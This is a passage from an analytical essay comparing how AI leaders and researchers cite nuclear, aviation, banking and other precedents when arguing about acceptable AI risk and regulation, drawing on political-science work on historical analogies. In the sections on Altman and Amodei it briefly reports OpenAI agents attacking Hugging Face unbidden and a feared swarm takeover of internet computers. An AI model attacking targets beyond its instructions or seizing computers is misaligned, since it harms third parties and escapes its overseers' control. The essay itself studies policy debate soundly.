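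The NRC instead took the risks people already faced as a reason to keep the new one small, and allowed reactors to add only a thousandth to them. If we apply the same rule to extinction and use Ord's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics as the existing risk, AI could add a yearly risk of about 1 in 3 million. A thousandth is somewhat arbitrary, and a thousand technologies that each added that much would still double the risk. But the rule prevents people from citing an existing risk to justify a new one of the same size.

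People may also endure a risk without having agreed to it. When American road deaths fell in the first half of 2025, Peter Simshauser, chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, welcomed the improvement but still called the numbers "far too high". Drivers at least have some choice about driving, and it gets them to work. Hardly anyone had a say in the risk of nuclear war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to pursue negotiations towards disarmament, so it is odd to cite that risk as evidence of what people will accept.

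The benefits and alternatives differ as well. A commuter in a town without buses may have to drive to work, while an AI company can often build a narrower system or test for another six months. A government can later lower a speed limit or close a reactor. Nuclear weapons are much harder to get rid of, because a country that disarms alone may be vulnerable. If people tolerate an existing danger like nuclear weapons because nobody has found a safe way to end it, their tolerance is a poor reason to create a new one, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

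Anyone who considers AI's risk acceptable has to argue for it on AI's own merits. The risk isn't necessarily too high. The benefits could be larger than those of cars and reactors combined, and the patients who would die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either.

### Consistency and offsets

The best reply is that if a nuclear war and an AI disaster would be equally bad and equally likely, a person who accepts the first risk but not the second should be able to name a relevant difference other than familiarity. The Atomic Industrial Forum applied the same demand for consistency to spending. It wanted each dollar spent on reactor safety to buy about as much protection as a dollar spent elsewhere, and suggested a price of about $1 million per life saved. By this reasoning, a country that spends billions to prevent an unlikely AI catastrophe while neglecting cheap measures against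 pandemics saves fewer lives than it could.

I think that argument is right, but it isn't a reason to accept more AI risk, because a government can also become consistent by reducing the danger of nuclear war. The prices also support spending a lot on AI safety. The NRC's advisers suggested spending up to $5 million, in 1980 dollars, to prevent an early death. At that price, and without the extra weighting for large accidents, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $40 billion.

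A better version of the reply is that AI might reduce the other dangers, for example by detecting outbreaks early or designing vaccines quickly. Pandemics would then be relevant because AI could prevent some of them, regardless of how much risk from them people have tolerated in the past.

The NRC's advisers used a comparison of this kind in 1980. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For a nuclear plant generating the same amount of electricity, they proposed a limit of 10 cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The comparison was reasonable because nuclear power can directly replace coal power and researchers could estimate the deaths from both.

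For AI, the reply has to meet three conditions. AI must still reduce other risks after subtracting any danger it adds, such as help with biological weapons. The reduction must be larger than AI's own risk, and a safer or slower kind of AI must be unable to deliver most of it. On Ord's numbers, the argument fails the second condition. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the century, while his figures for nuclear war and pandemics add up to about 3.4 percent, so AI would add more risk than it removed even if it abolished both. Someone who put AI's risk at 1 in 1,000 would reach the opposite conclusion, because removing only a tenth of the other risks would outweigh it.

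By the same figures, if AI would end all risk of nuclear war and pandemics as soon as it arrived, waiting a year would add about 0.034 percentage points of existential risk. A pause that lowered AI's own risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would remove about three times that much.

### Stuart Russell's comparison with reactors

The most explicit figure for acceptable risk in the AI debate comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

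The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, a thousand times looser than Russell's starting figure. At that rate, the more than ninety reactors in the United States would have roughly one damaged core a century. In 1990 the commission praised manufacturers who were aiming for 1 in 100,000 in new designs, but declined to make it a requirement. Some recent designs may well come near Russell's figure on paper, though regulators will accept more risk than that.

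The number may gain authority as people repeat it. Shortform's summary of a December 2025 podcast interview with Russell describes "less than 1 in 100 million annually" as similar to safety standards in industries such as nuclear power. But that limit is a hundred times stricter than the NRC's guideline for a large release of radiation.

Russell's multiplier also depends on how dangerous AI is now. If the acceptable risk is 1 in 100 million a year and AI is 100,000 times too dangerous, the present risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A limit of 1 in a billion and a multiplier of a million give the same result. Over a century, that comes to about 1 in 10, close to Ord's estimate and probably lower than some executives would say. The same article reports that Amodei put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25 percent and that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said 10 percent, though neither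 figure covers a stated period.

If Russell had started from the official benchmark and kept the rest of his reasoning, he would still have found AI too dangerous, but by a much smaller factor of 100 to 1,000. But he is also very lenient in treating extinction as only 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown. The meltdown at Three Mile Island has not been shown to have killed anyone, and weighting the two by deaths would give a far stricter limit than his. His benchmark and his weighting therefore err in opposite directions, and the final figure is best taken as a rough statement of what almost everyone already believes, that extinction should be much less likely than a reactor accident.

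The figure seems to fit the policies he wants. According to NDTV, he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, and a number suits that request. He also signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, and in practice this limit would probably work as a ban. In 1980 the NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a reactor core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, given sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures. If reactor engineers couldn't prove that, no AI company could prove a risk of 1 in 100 million for a system that nobody has built.

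An opponent could also cite the nuclear precedent to argue that regulators can license AI without a numerical estimate of its risk. No method existed for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, and by then the government had been licensing reactors for years. Officials relied instead on pessimistic assumptions, strong containment buildings and several layers of protection. Russell would presumably answer that there was a limit to the harm the worst reactor accident could do, and that no such limit applies to losing control of a superintelligence.

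Others who want risk quantified have been less definite about the acceptable limit. Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant," which estimates the risk but does not set a limit, though his own estimate of 90 percent would fail every standard in the table. Akash Wasil and colleagues come closer to setting a limit with preset thresholds borrowed from reactor safety.

Amodei's position is the hardest to reconcile with a numerical limit on risk. He wants a regulator modelled on the FAA, yet his 25 percent estimate is far higher than any risk aviation officials would accept, and his company continues to build more powerful models. He could reply that the danger would hardly shrink if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't. Russell has some sympathy with this argument. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to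 disarm but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. For a single company, then, the relevant figure is how much its own decision changes the risk. But a government that can stop every company in its territory at once is responsible for nearly all the risk those companies create, and it can cite only foreign competition as a reason not to stop them.

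## Speakers who changed their precedents

Between January and September 2026, Dario Amodei compared advanced chips to nuclear weapons, AI models to aircraft, and AI companies to banks. Over the same months he called for stricter policies, moving from disclosure rules to compulsory tests and then to slower development. He held the same job throughout, so his job can't explain these changes, though it might explain why he disagrees with Jensen Huang.

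If motivated selection is the explanation, speakers should change their precedents when they change the policy they support, whereas the shared-cause explanation predicts the change when their beliefs about AI change. People often change all three at about the same time, and in those cases the order of the changes is the most important evidence.

### Sam Altman

In 2019, before most people had heard of OpenAI, Altman told a New York Times reporter that the Manhattan Project had the level of ambition his company aspired to. He was talking about scale, much as Trump was in his Genesis Mission order six years later.

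At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Sam Altman used three precedents for different purposes. He said AI could be "a printing press moment" if people worked together to make it one. On faked images, he recalled that Photoshop had fooled people for a while, until they learned to doubt pictures. For the most powerful systems, he wanted a US agency that could grant and withdraw licences, and he thought the rules would eventually have to be global. He admitted that calling for global rules sounded naive, but cited the IAEA as a precedent.

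Six days later Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a proposal on OpenAI's website. They wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies that people couldn't just react to after something went wrong. But they thought existing models were about as risky as other internet technologies, and they didn't want licences or audits for weaker systems.

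The three men therefore applied the nuclear precedent to systems that nobody had built and the internet precedent to the ones OpenAI was selling. This distinction was convenient for the company, but it was also reasonable, since the chatbots of 2023 could do far less harm than a nuclear reactor or bomb.

By July 2024 the nuclear agency had become less central to Altman's argument. In a Washington Post article he called it "just one potential model" and suggested another, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates web addresses. That body has no inspectors and couldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

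In May 2025 Altman testified again, at a hearing of Ted Cruz's committee about winning the AI race. He said AI would be at least as big as the internet and maybe bigger. Cruz asked what would happen if America copied Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single light federal framework. Two years earlier he had proposed licences himself. Since then, OpenAI had published its Blueprint, which includes a story about the Red Flag Act.

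Altman's expectations for the technology had, if anything, risen. That January he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, and was turning towards superintelligence. His 2023 proposal implied that the nuclear precedent would become more relevant as superintelligence came closer, but he instead cited the internet to the committee most likely to write the law. His choice of precedent changed following his change of policy, as motivated selection predicts.

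Such changes can also have innocent explanations. Someone can come to think that AI will be more powerful but less dangerous, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. Cruz's question was about Europe's broad rules, so Altman could have rejected those and still favoured a licence for the few most powerful systems, though he didn't say so in his answer.

He hadn't given up the nuclear comparison either. Two months after the hearing, he told the comedian Theo Von that there are moments in science when researchers ask what they have done, and gave the Manhattan Project as an example. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language retelling of a Foreign Affairs article on the nuclear analogy, also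 reports that he often mentions the agency when asked how to regulate AI. His choice of precedent seems to depend more on the audience than on the date. He cited the Manhattan Project to a comedian and the IAEA to foreign governments, but he talked about the internet in front of a committee chairman who opposed regulation.

| Date | Audience | Precedent | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Printing press, Photoshop, IAEA | Licences for the most capable systems, and global rules |
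| 22 May 2023 | Readers of OpenAI's website | IAEA for superintelligence, the internet for existing models | International inspection above a threshold |
| July 2024 | Washington Post readers | IAEA, the body that coordinates web addresses | An American-led coalition on AI |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | The internet | One light federal framework |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi | IAEA | International coordination |
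| September 2026 | Followers on X | None in the posts that the press quoted | Slower development and outside evaluators |

In September 2026 Altman changed his policy again. He agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

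That reply appeals to one man's ambition and cites no earlier technology. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face, which gave Altman new evidence of danger and a reputation to repair. His September statements contain no precedent to compare with his earlier ones, so we can't tell from them which of these mattered more.

### Amodei's two lines of comparison

Amodei started with aircraft, cited the bomb in January 2026, and returned to aircraft in June. On 25 July 2023 he told the Senate subcommittee that people should think of the coming AI models as like cars or airplanes, which are very useful but can kill if badly designed or misused. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government experts. He also asked the government to secure the supply of chips.

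Dario Amodei's nuclear comparisons have mostly been about rivalry between countries. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies build a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that joined them. He likened this to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

The line about arming North Korea is part of the same argument. It appears in the part about China in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei published the essay on 26 January 2026.

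Elsewhere in the essay, when discussing terrorists, Amodei contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote 25 years earlier that building a bomb took rare materials and protected information, whereas newer technologies might put mass destruction within reach of small groups. This contrast is compatible with Amodei's comparison of AI to the bomb when he writes about China, because a terrorist only has to rent a finished model, while a government that wants to build one needs a great many chips.

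His third precedent is the ban on biological weapons. He doubts that most international agreements on AI will work, but he thinks rivals might cooperate against bioterrorism because they have signed treaties banning biological weapons. Those treaties have a mixed record. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. The precedent shows that hostile governments can agree on a ban, but not that they will obey it.

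In January he asked mainly for transparency laws for the models themselves, which would require companies to disclose their safety practices and test results. He didn't propose the regulation of cars, aircraft or drugs as a guide.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI "at least at the current stage", and asks for mandatory tests. He adds that the most powerful systems may "perhaps relatively soon" look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity as well as public safety, and that governments may then need tougher measures. Later, discussing geopolitics, he says AI resets it "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so" and asks for tighter controls on chip exports.

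This explains most of the difference between the January and June essays. In both, he compares AI to nuclear weapons when discussing which countries have it, and in June he also compares it to aircraft when discussing whether a company may release a product. An accelerationist might still say he should pick one comparison, but it is generally accepted that governments treat uranium differently depending on whether it is in a power station or crossing a border.

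His choice of precedent also depended on the policy he wanted. He mentioned aircraft in his 2023 testimony and his June 2026 essay, when he was asking for tests, but not in January 2026, when he was asking for disclosure. Motivated selection would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary problem-solving, since someone who wants compulsory tests will look for an agency that runs them, and the Federal Aviation Administration is an obvious one.

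Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. He wrote in June that the risks had become undeniable in the previous few months, above all because Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless rules, and Anthropic decided that transparency was the right approach for the time. He doesn't mention that in July 2023 he asked the Senate for pre-release testing, though in fairness he also told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy. Still, he was comparing models to aircraft three years before the evidence that he says made strict rules necessary, so that evidence may explain why he returned to the policy but not where the comparison came from.

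In the June essay, Amodei uses drug regulation as a model for regulating AI, but he also complains that new medicines take seven or eight years to get through regulators in America and Europe, partly because officials assume that most candidates fail and many are unsafe. He wants those agencies to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments and to avoid "excessive skepticism". He explains the difference by saying that AI brings dangers nobody has handled before, while AI may make drugs safer and more predictable than regulators expect. That is plausible, but drug regulation became slow partly because officials were trying to prevent harm, and an AI agency based on the same model could become slow for the same reason. Amodei doesn't say how he would prevent that.

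The nuclear half of his June comparison has also been overstated. According to Minval Politika, he describes the most powerful models as weaponizable nuclear materials. He had written only that they might one day look like that, and that policymakers shouldn't get ahead of themselves. The mistake may come from Minval Politika's retelling or from the article behind it, but anyone who relied on the retelling would think he had already dropped the comparison with aircraft.

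In June Amodei also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend its members and deny chips to adversaries. Its closest nuclear precedent may be American alliances rather than a treaty. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did much less to stop the spread of the bomb than American power did, because most allies held back when they believed the United States would defend them. South Korea and Japan are now discussing nuclear weapons as they come to doubt that protection. The article opposes an AI treaty, but if its history is right, Amodei's coalition looks more promising. It also looks more fragile, because it would depend on members continuing to trust the United States.

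### From "untenable" to "we must slow the pace"

Amodei made his largest change of policy in the autumn. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that if some companies or countries held back, others would carry on. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

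He changed his position less than those two sentences suggest. In January he had already described a way to slow AI development slightly, in which export controls would hold China back for a few years and democracies would use the time to build AI more carefully. In September he still wanted export controls, and he said that pacing didn't mean halting the training of new models.

He says he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up the work of building the next AI since about the summer, and because, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. In 2023, he says, he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were so weak that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from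 experiments on bacteria. None of these claims about AI depends on an earlier technology.

He cites precedents when he describes how a slowdown would work. He wants independent evaluators with the same access as employees inside each leading company, and notes that bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. This precedent supports giving evaluators access, but it is weak evidence that access would be enough to fix problems. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who can only report what they find could fail in the same way.

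He also mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Falcucci's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. Those talks began in November 1969, more than twenty years after the first Soviet bomb, and took two and a half years to produce an agreement. If Amodei is right about the swarm, diplomats negotiating over AI would have a fraction of that time. The agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. A rule that capped only the computing power used in training could leave a similar gap, because companies would put more effort into better methods.

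Falcucci instead concludes from the talks that rivals should start from a danger they both recognise. He thinks Amodei made this harder by calling China authoritarian and a grave danger. China's reaction gives him some support. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation that included limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also argued that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejected the idea that developing it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, no precedent can supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the builders' choices would change it.

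| Date | Audience | Precedent and what he compared it to | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Cars and airplanes, for models | Safety tests before release, secure chip supply |
| October 2024 | Readers of his website | Atoms for Peace, for sharing AI with allies | A coalition of democracies with a lead in AI |
| January 2026 | The same | Nuclear weapons, for chip sales | Transparency laws and export controls |
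| June 2026 | The same | Cars, aircraft and drugs, for models now | Compulsory tests, with power to block a release |
| June 2026 | The same | Nuclear weapons, for AI as a source of national power | Tighter export controls |
| September 2026 | The same | Bank supervisors, for outside evaluators | Slower gains in capability |

The shared-cause explanation fits Amodei's sequence better than Altman's. Amodei's comparisons for a given subject are fairly stable, and his policy became stricter when he described the technology as more dangerous. The idea that precedents led him to his conclusions has the least support, since recent events led him to ask for a slowdown and he then looked for institutions that might carry it out.

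Self-interest could still have shaped his beliefs. The Indian Express points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto reports that some readers took the September essay for marketing. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also suit a company already near the front. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful work can make AI's risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. If so, motivated reasoning affected what Amodei believes about AI, and his precedents followed from that belief. A list of his precedents can't show whether this happened, because he would cite the same ones if he had come to the belief another way.

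### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly that AI might destroy humanity.

Hinton was using a nuclear precedent long before that. At a scientific meeting in 2015, he said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he kept working on it, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who said that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. The New York Times reported in May 2023, when Hinton left Google, that he used to paraphrase this line when people asked about the dangers of his work, but had stopped.

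In the same interview he used the nuclear precedent differently. He said that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could tell whether a company or country was secretly working on AI. He wanted scientists to learn how to control the technology before anyone scaled it up further. Later he argued that rival countries could cooperate against an AI takeover, as the Americans and Soviets had cooperated to avoid a nuclear war that both would lose.

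He also kept using the gentler comparisons. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that AI was comparable in scale to the Industrial Revolution, electricity or perhaps the wheel. When he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he cited the Industrial Revolution again, but added that machines would exceed people in intellect instead of strength, and that nobody has experience of living with things smarter than themselves.

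Hinton's belief changed first. He had expected AI to need another 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people. Large language models convinced him that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because thousands of copies can share whatever any one of them learns. He then drew new lessons from precedents he already had, which fits the shared-cause explanation well. Leaving Google also freed him to speak, so his interests changed in the same spring. But he told CBS in March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, which suggests that he had changed his mind before he left Google.

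Bengio began citing the nuclear precedent when he changed his policy position. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he began to think that human-level AI, which he had expected to take decades or even centuries, might be only years away. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He defended it in a blog post that April, writing that the world had managed to regulate nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. That summary is generous, since the first plan for international control failed and the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. By July, when he testified beside Amodei, he was asking for licences, independent audits and secure laboratories under multilateral oversight.

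| Date | Speaker and audience | Precedent | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hinton, scientific meeting | Oppenheimer's remark about sweet problems | None |
| March 2023 | Hinton, CBS interview | Industrial Revolution, electricity, the wheel | None tied to the comparison |
| April 2023 | Bengio, blog | Control of nuclear weapons after 1945 | A pause and an international agreement |
| May 2023 | Hinton, New York Times interview | Nuclear weapons, as a contrast | Learn to control AI before scaling it up |
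| October 2024 | Hinton, on winning the Nobel Prize | Industrial Revolution | More research on keeping control |

When a speaker begins citing a precedent in the same weeks as they begin backing a policy, the precedent could be a reason for the policy or a way of selling it. Bengio's case supports the shared-cause explanation a little more than motivated selection, because he revised his forecast for AI before he asked for a treaty, and because the new view was painful for him. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

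He has also described motivated reasoning in himself, which few people in this debate have done. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that he had met the arguments about catastrophic risk years earlier, including in a book by Stuart Russell, but hadn't taken them seriously enough. He thought this was partly because researchers want to feel good about their work and find it painful to think that it could do great harm. By his account, that wish affected how closely he examined the danger, years before he needed a precedent for a treaty.

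## Whether precedents produce conclusions or justify them

Bengio could report on his own motives, but outsiders have to infer most speakers' motives from their words and actions. Political scientists have worked for decades on the same problem with leaders who cite earlier wars to explain decisions about new ones.

In January 1991, two comparisons dominated the American debate over whether to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Supporters of war cited the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and had to fight him a year later anyway. Opponents cited Vietnam. The House of Representatives authorised force by 250 votes to 183, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, and the Senate by 52 to 47.

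Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested whether the two analogies shaped how members of Congress decided. They concluded that members mostly used them as "post-hoc justifications" for choices that ideology and party had already determined.

This is the best-known evidence that politicians choose precedents to fit their conclusions, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause for both. Suppose a member believes that dictators keep taking territory until someone stops them. That belief makes Munich look like the right comparison and war look like the right policy, and it may also be part of why the member belongs to the more hawkish party. Controlling for ideology would then leave the analogy little to explain, even if the member chose it sincerely. The finding does count against the idea that the analogy came first and produced the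 vote.

In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, David Cameron asked Britain's House of Commons to support military action against Syria in principle. He lost by 285 votes to 272, with 30 of his own Conservative MPs voting against him. Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*, found that members of all parties cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a warning, and contrasted this with Congress in 1991, where the analogies followed party lines.

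When members of different parties cite the same precedent, that is weak evidence of sincerity. Kaarbo and Kenealy say that MPs who would have opposed intervention anyway probably used the Iraq precedent strategically, and that divisions within the parties matched different uses of it. They also admit that strategic use is hard to tell from sincere use.

Much of the argument about Iraq concerned how the government had made its decision rather than the war itself. Some MPs remembered the faulty intelligence and wanted UN inspectors to finish their work first. Others replied that the government had since reformed its handling of intelligence, so the precedent no longer applied. Richard Blumenthal's warning about social media was similarly about how Congress behaves.

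Taylor and Rourke's method would be hard to repeat for AI, because people arguing about AI have dozens of comparisons and usually no vote, whereas members of Congress in 1991 had two famous analogies and one vote. Party is also a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who are from opposite parties, wrote a bill together. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that seeing AI as a high risk predicted public support for regulating it, but political ideology didn't. A study of AI precedents would therefore have to measure people's beliefs about the technology directly.

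### Korea, Vietnam and the detail of a policy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that analogies can influence a decision. He used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to study how Lyndon Johnson's government went to war in Vietnam in 1965.

Khong says an analogy can do six things for a decision-maker: define the situation, show what is at stake, suggest a response, and help to judge whether that response would succeed, whether it is moral and what could go wrong. The analogy with the Korean War did all six for Johnson's advisers. It presented Vietnam as a communist North invading a South, with American credibility at stake, and it suggested that American troops could save the South and would be right to try. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea in 1950 when American forces advanced towards its border.

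The warning matters most for Khong's case. Anyone who wanted to justify a war could have cited Korea for the first five points and left out China. But Johnson's government increased the bombing gradually and didn't invade the North, although some of its generals wanted a much harder campaign. Khong argues that the Korean precedent explains why the government chose this way of fighting over others, and that a general wish to resist communism doesn't. A sceptic can answer that officials had reason to fear China without thinking of Korea.

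He also points out that officials used the same analogies in private, where they had no voters to persuade. George Bush did too. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, recounts that at a meeting the day after the September 11 attacks, Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered "the wrong analogy". He had Vietnam in mind and wanted to prepare the country for a long conflict. Private remarks are better evidence of how officials reasoned than speeches are, although officials in closed meetings are often trying to persuade each other.

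Mumford thinks that since 2001 politicians and commentators have increasingly chosen analogies for ideological purposes. Supporters of invading Iraq compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the war to Vietnam.

David and Prémont, in *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, argue that one of those comparisons was sincere. Bush's officials modelled their plans for Iraq on the rebuilding of Germany after 1945, and the removal of Saddam's party from public life on the removal of the Nazis. An adviser who flew to Baghdad in the spring of 2003 noticed that every colleague still awake on the plane was reading about the American occupations of Germany and Japan. They weren't reading to impress voters, which suggests that they believed in the comparison.

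But the officials had already decided to invade, and David and Prémont also say they needed a victorious precedent to win public support. They quote a finding that Donald Rumsfeld's thinking about Iraq had influenced his view of Afghanistan "rather than vice versa". If so, his conclusion about Iraq shaped the lesson he drew from Afghanistan. The Bush administration may have used Germany partly to sell the war and partly to plan the occupation, and it seems to have believed the comparison enough to make serious planning mistakes because of it.

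Both of Khong's tests can be applied to AI. Private documents are scarce, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk made public a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman asked him whether Altman's start-up investment firm should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman was using the comparison four years before he made it to a reporter. However, he was proposing a project of a certain scale, not arguing about how much risk to accept.

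The test of detail gives mixed results. The European Commission passes, because a wish for strict AI rules alone would not have led it to CE marks and industry standards committees. The precedent of product safety shaped the law, including its early neglect of general-purpose models. ControlAI also changed its proposal after studying why the 1946 plan for atomic energy failed. OpenAI's blueprint does worse, since someone could delete the Red Flag Act from it without changing a single request. Institutional precedents generally do better, perhaps because anyone who copies an institution has to look at how it works.

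### How much a precedent persuades an audience

Speakers have a motive to pick convenient precedents only if precedents persuade people, or if the speakers think they do. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) tested whether precedents persuade people in three survey experiments with 4,444 American adults. Each participant read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's decision. Some also read a historical analogy that the president gave as the reason, and the rest read no reason.

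The first experiment had 1,166 participants. In its scenarios, the president cited Munich when responding to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or the Cuban Missile Crisis when responding to a Chinese base in Panama. The second experiment had 1,809 participants. In its scenarios, the president sent troops to stop mass killing in Myanmar and cited the war in Bosnia, or bombed Iran's nuclear sites and cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War. The third experiment, with 1,469 participants, returned to the Taiwan scenario and compared the Munich analogy with two other reasons, the president's gut feeling and expert advice.

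| What participants thought | Average effect of the analogy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The president chose the best strategy | 7.4 |
| The policy is likely to succeed | 7.8 |
| Its benefits outweigh its costs | 5.8 |
| The country has a moral duty to intervene | 4.6 |
| The president has good qualities, such as competence | 14.2 |

The largest effect was on what people thought of the president. A speaker might therefore cite history to look well informed, whether or not it builds support for the policy. Citing Vietnam and the Philippines had no statistically significant effect on whether people thought the president had chosen the best strategy. Blair and colleagues think this is because those precedents count against overthrowing Iran's government but don't directly support the limited strike the president chose.

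The analogy persuaded people more than gut feeling did, but no more than expert advice. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that other justifications work in similar ways. The 7.4 points therefore mostly measure the effect of giving a sensible reason rather than none. It is unclear, then, why leaders cite history when they could cite their experts. Blair and colleagues suggest that leaders may overestimate how much history persuades the public, or, as Khong would say, that it helps leaders make up their own minds.

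The Iran result may be the most useful one for AI. Comparing AI to electricity suggests that AI will be valuable, but doesn't directly support selling chips to China or pre-empting state laws, so the comparison may persuade fewer people than Huang hopes. The same goes for comparing AI to nuclear weapons to support, say, a reporting rule. Aircraft certification is closer to what Amodei asked for, so that comparison should be more persuasive.

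The experiments also differ from the AI debate in other ways. Participants were judging a president in a crisis they had just read about, while many people already have an opinion of AI from using it. Blair and colleagues found roughly the same effects among Republicans and Democrats, but they also cite research from Chile, where comparing police violence to the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it. Comparing AI to the bomb could likewise persuade only people already inclined to worry about AI. Most importantly, the experimenters chose which analogy people read, so their results can't show why a speaker chooses one.

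### The statements side by side

Altman, Andreessen and Amodei each appear more than once in the table because they used different precedents for different purposes. Zhao and Weidinger work for developers but appear with the safety advocates because they were arguing for restraint.

| Position | Speaker | Precedent | Use | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Huang, 2026 | Electricity, microprocessors | Permissive | Chip sales to China |
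| Developer | OpenAI, 2025 | Red Flag Act, American cars | Permissive | Federal pre-emption of state rules |
| Developer | Altman, 2023 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Institutional model | Inspection of superintelligence projects |
| Developer | Altman, 2025 | The internet | Permissive | One light federal framework |
| Developer | Amodei, January 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Cautionary | Export controls on chips |
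| Developer | Amodei, June 2026 | Aircraft certification | Institutional model | Compulsory tests before release |
| Accelerationist | Andreessen, 2023 | Panics over cars, radio and the internet | Permissive | Few new restrictions |
| Accelerationist | Andreessen, 2023 | Civilian nuclear power | Permissive | No precautionary principle |
| Accelerationist | Andreessen, 2023 | The atomic bomb, as a shield | Permissive | Faster development |
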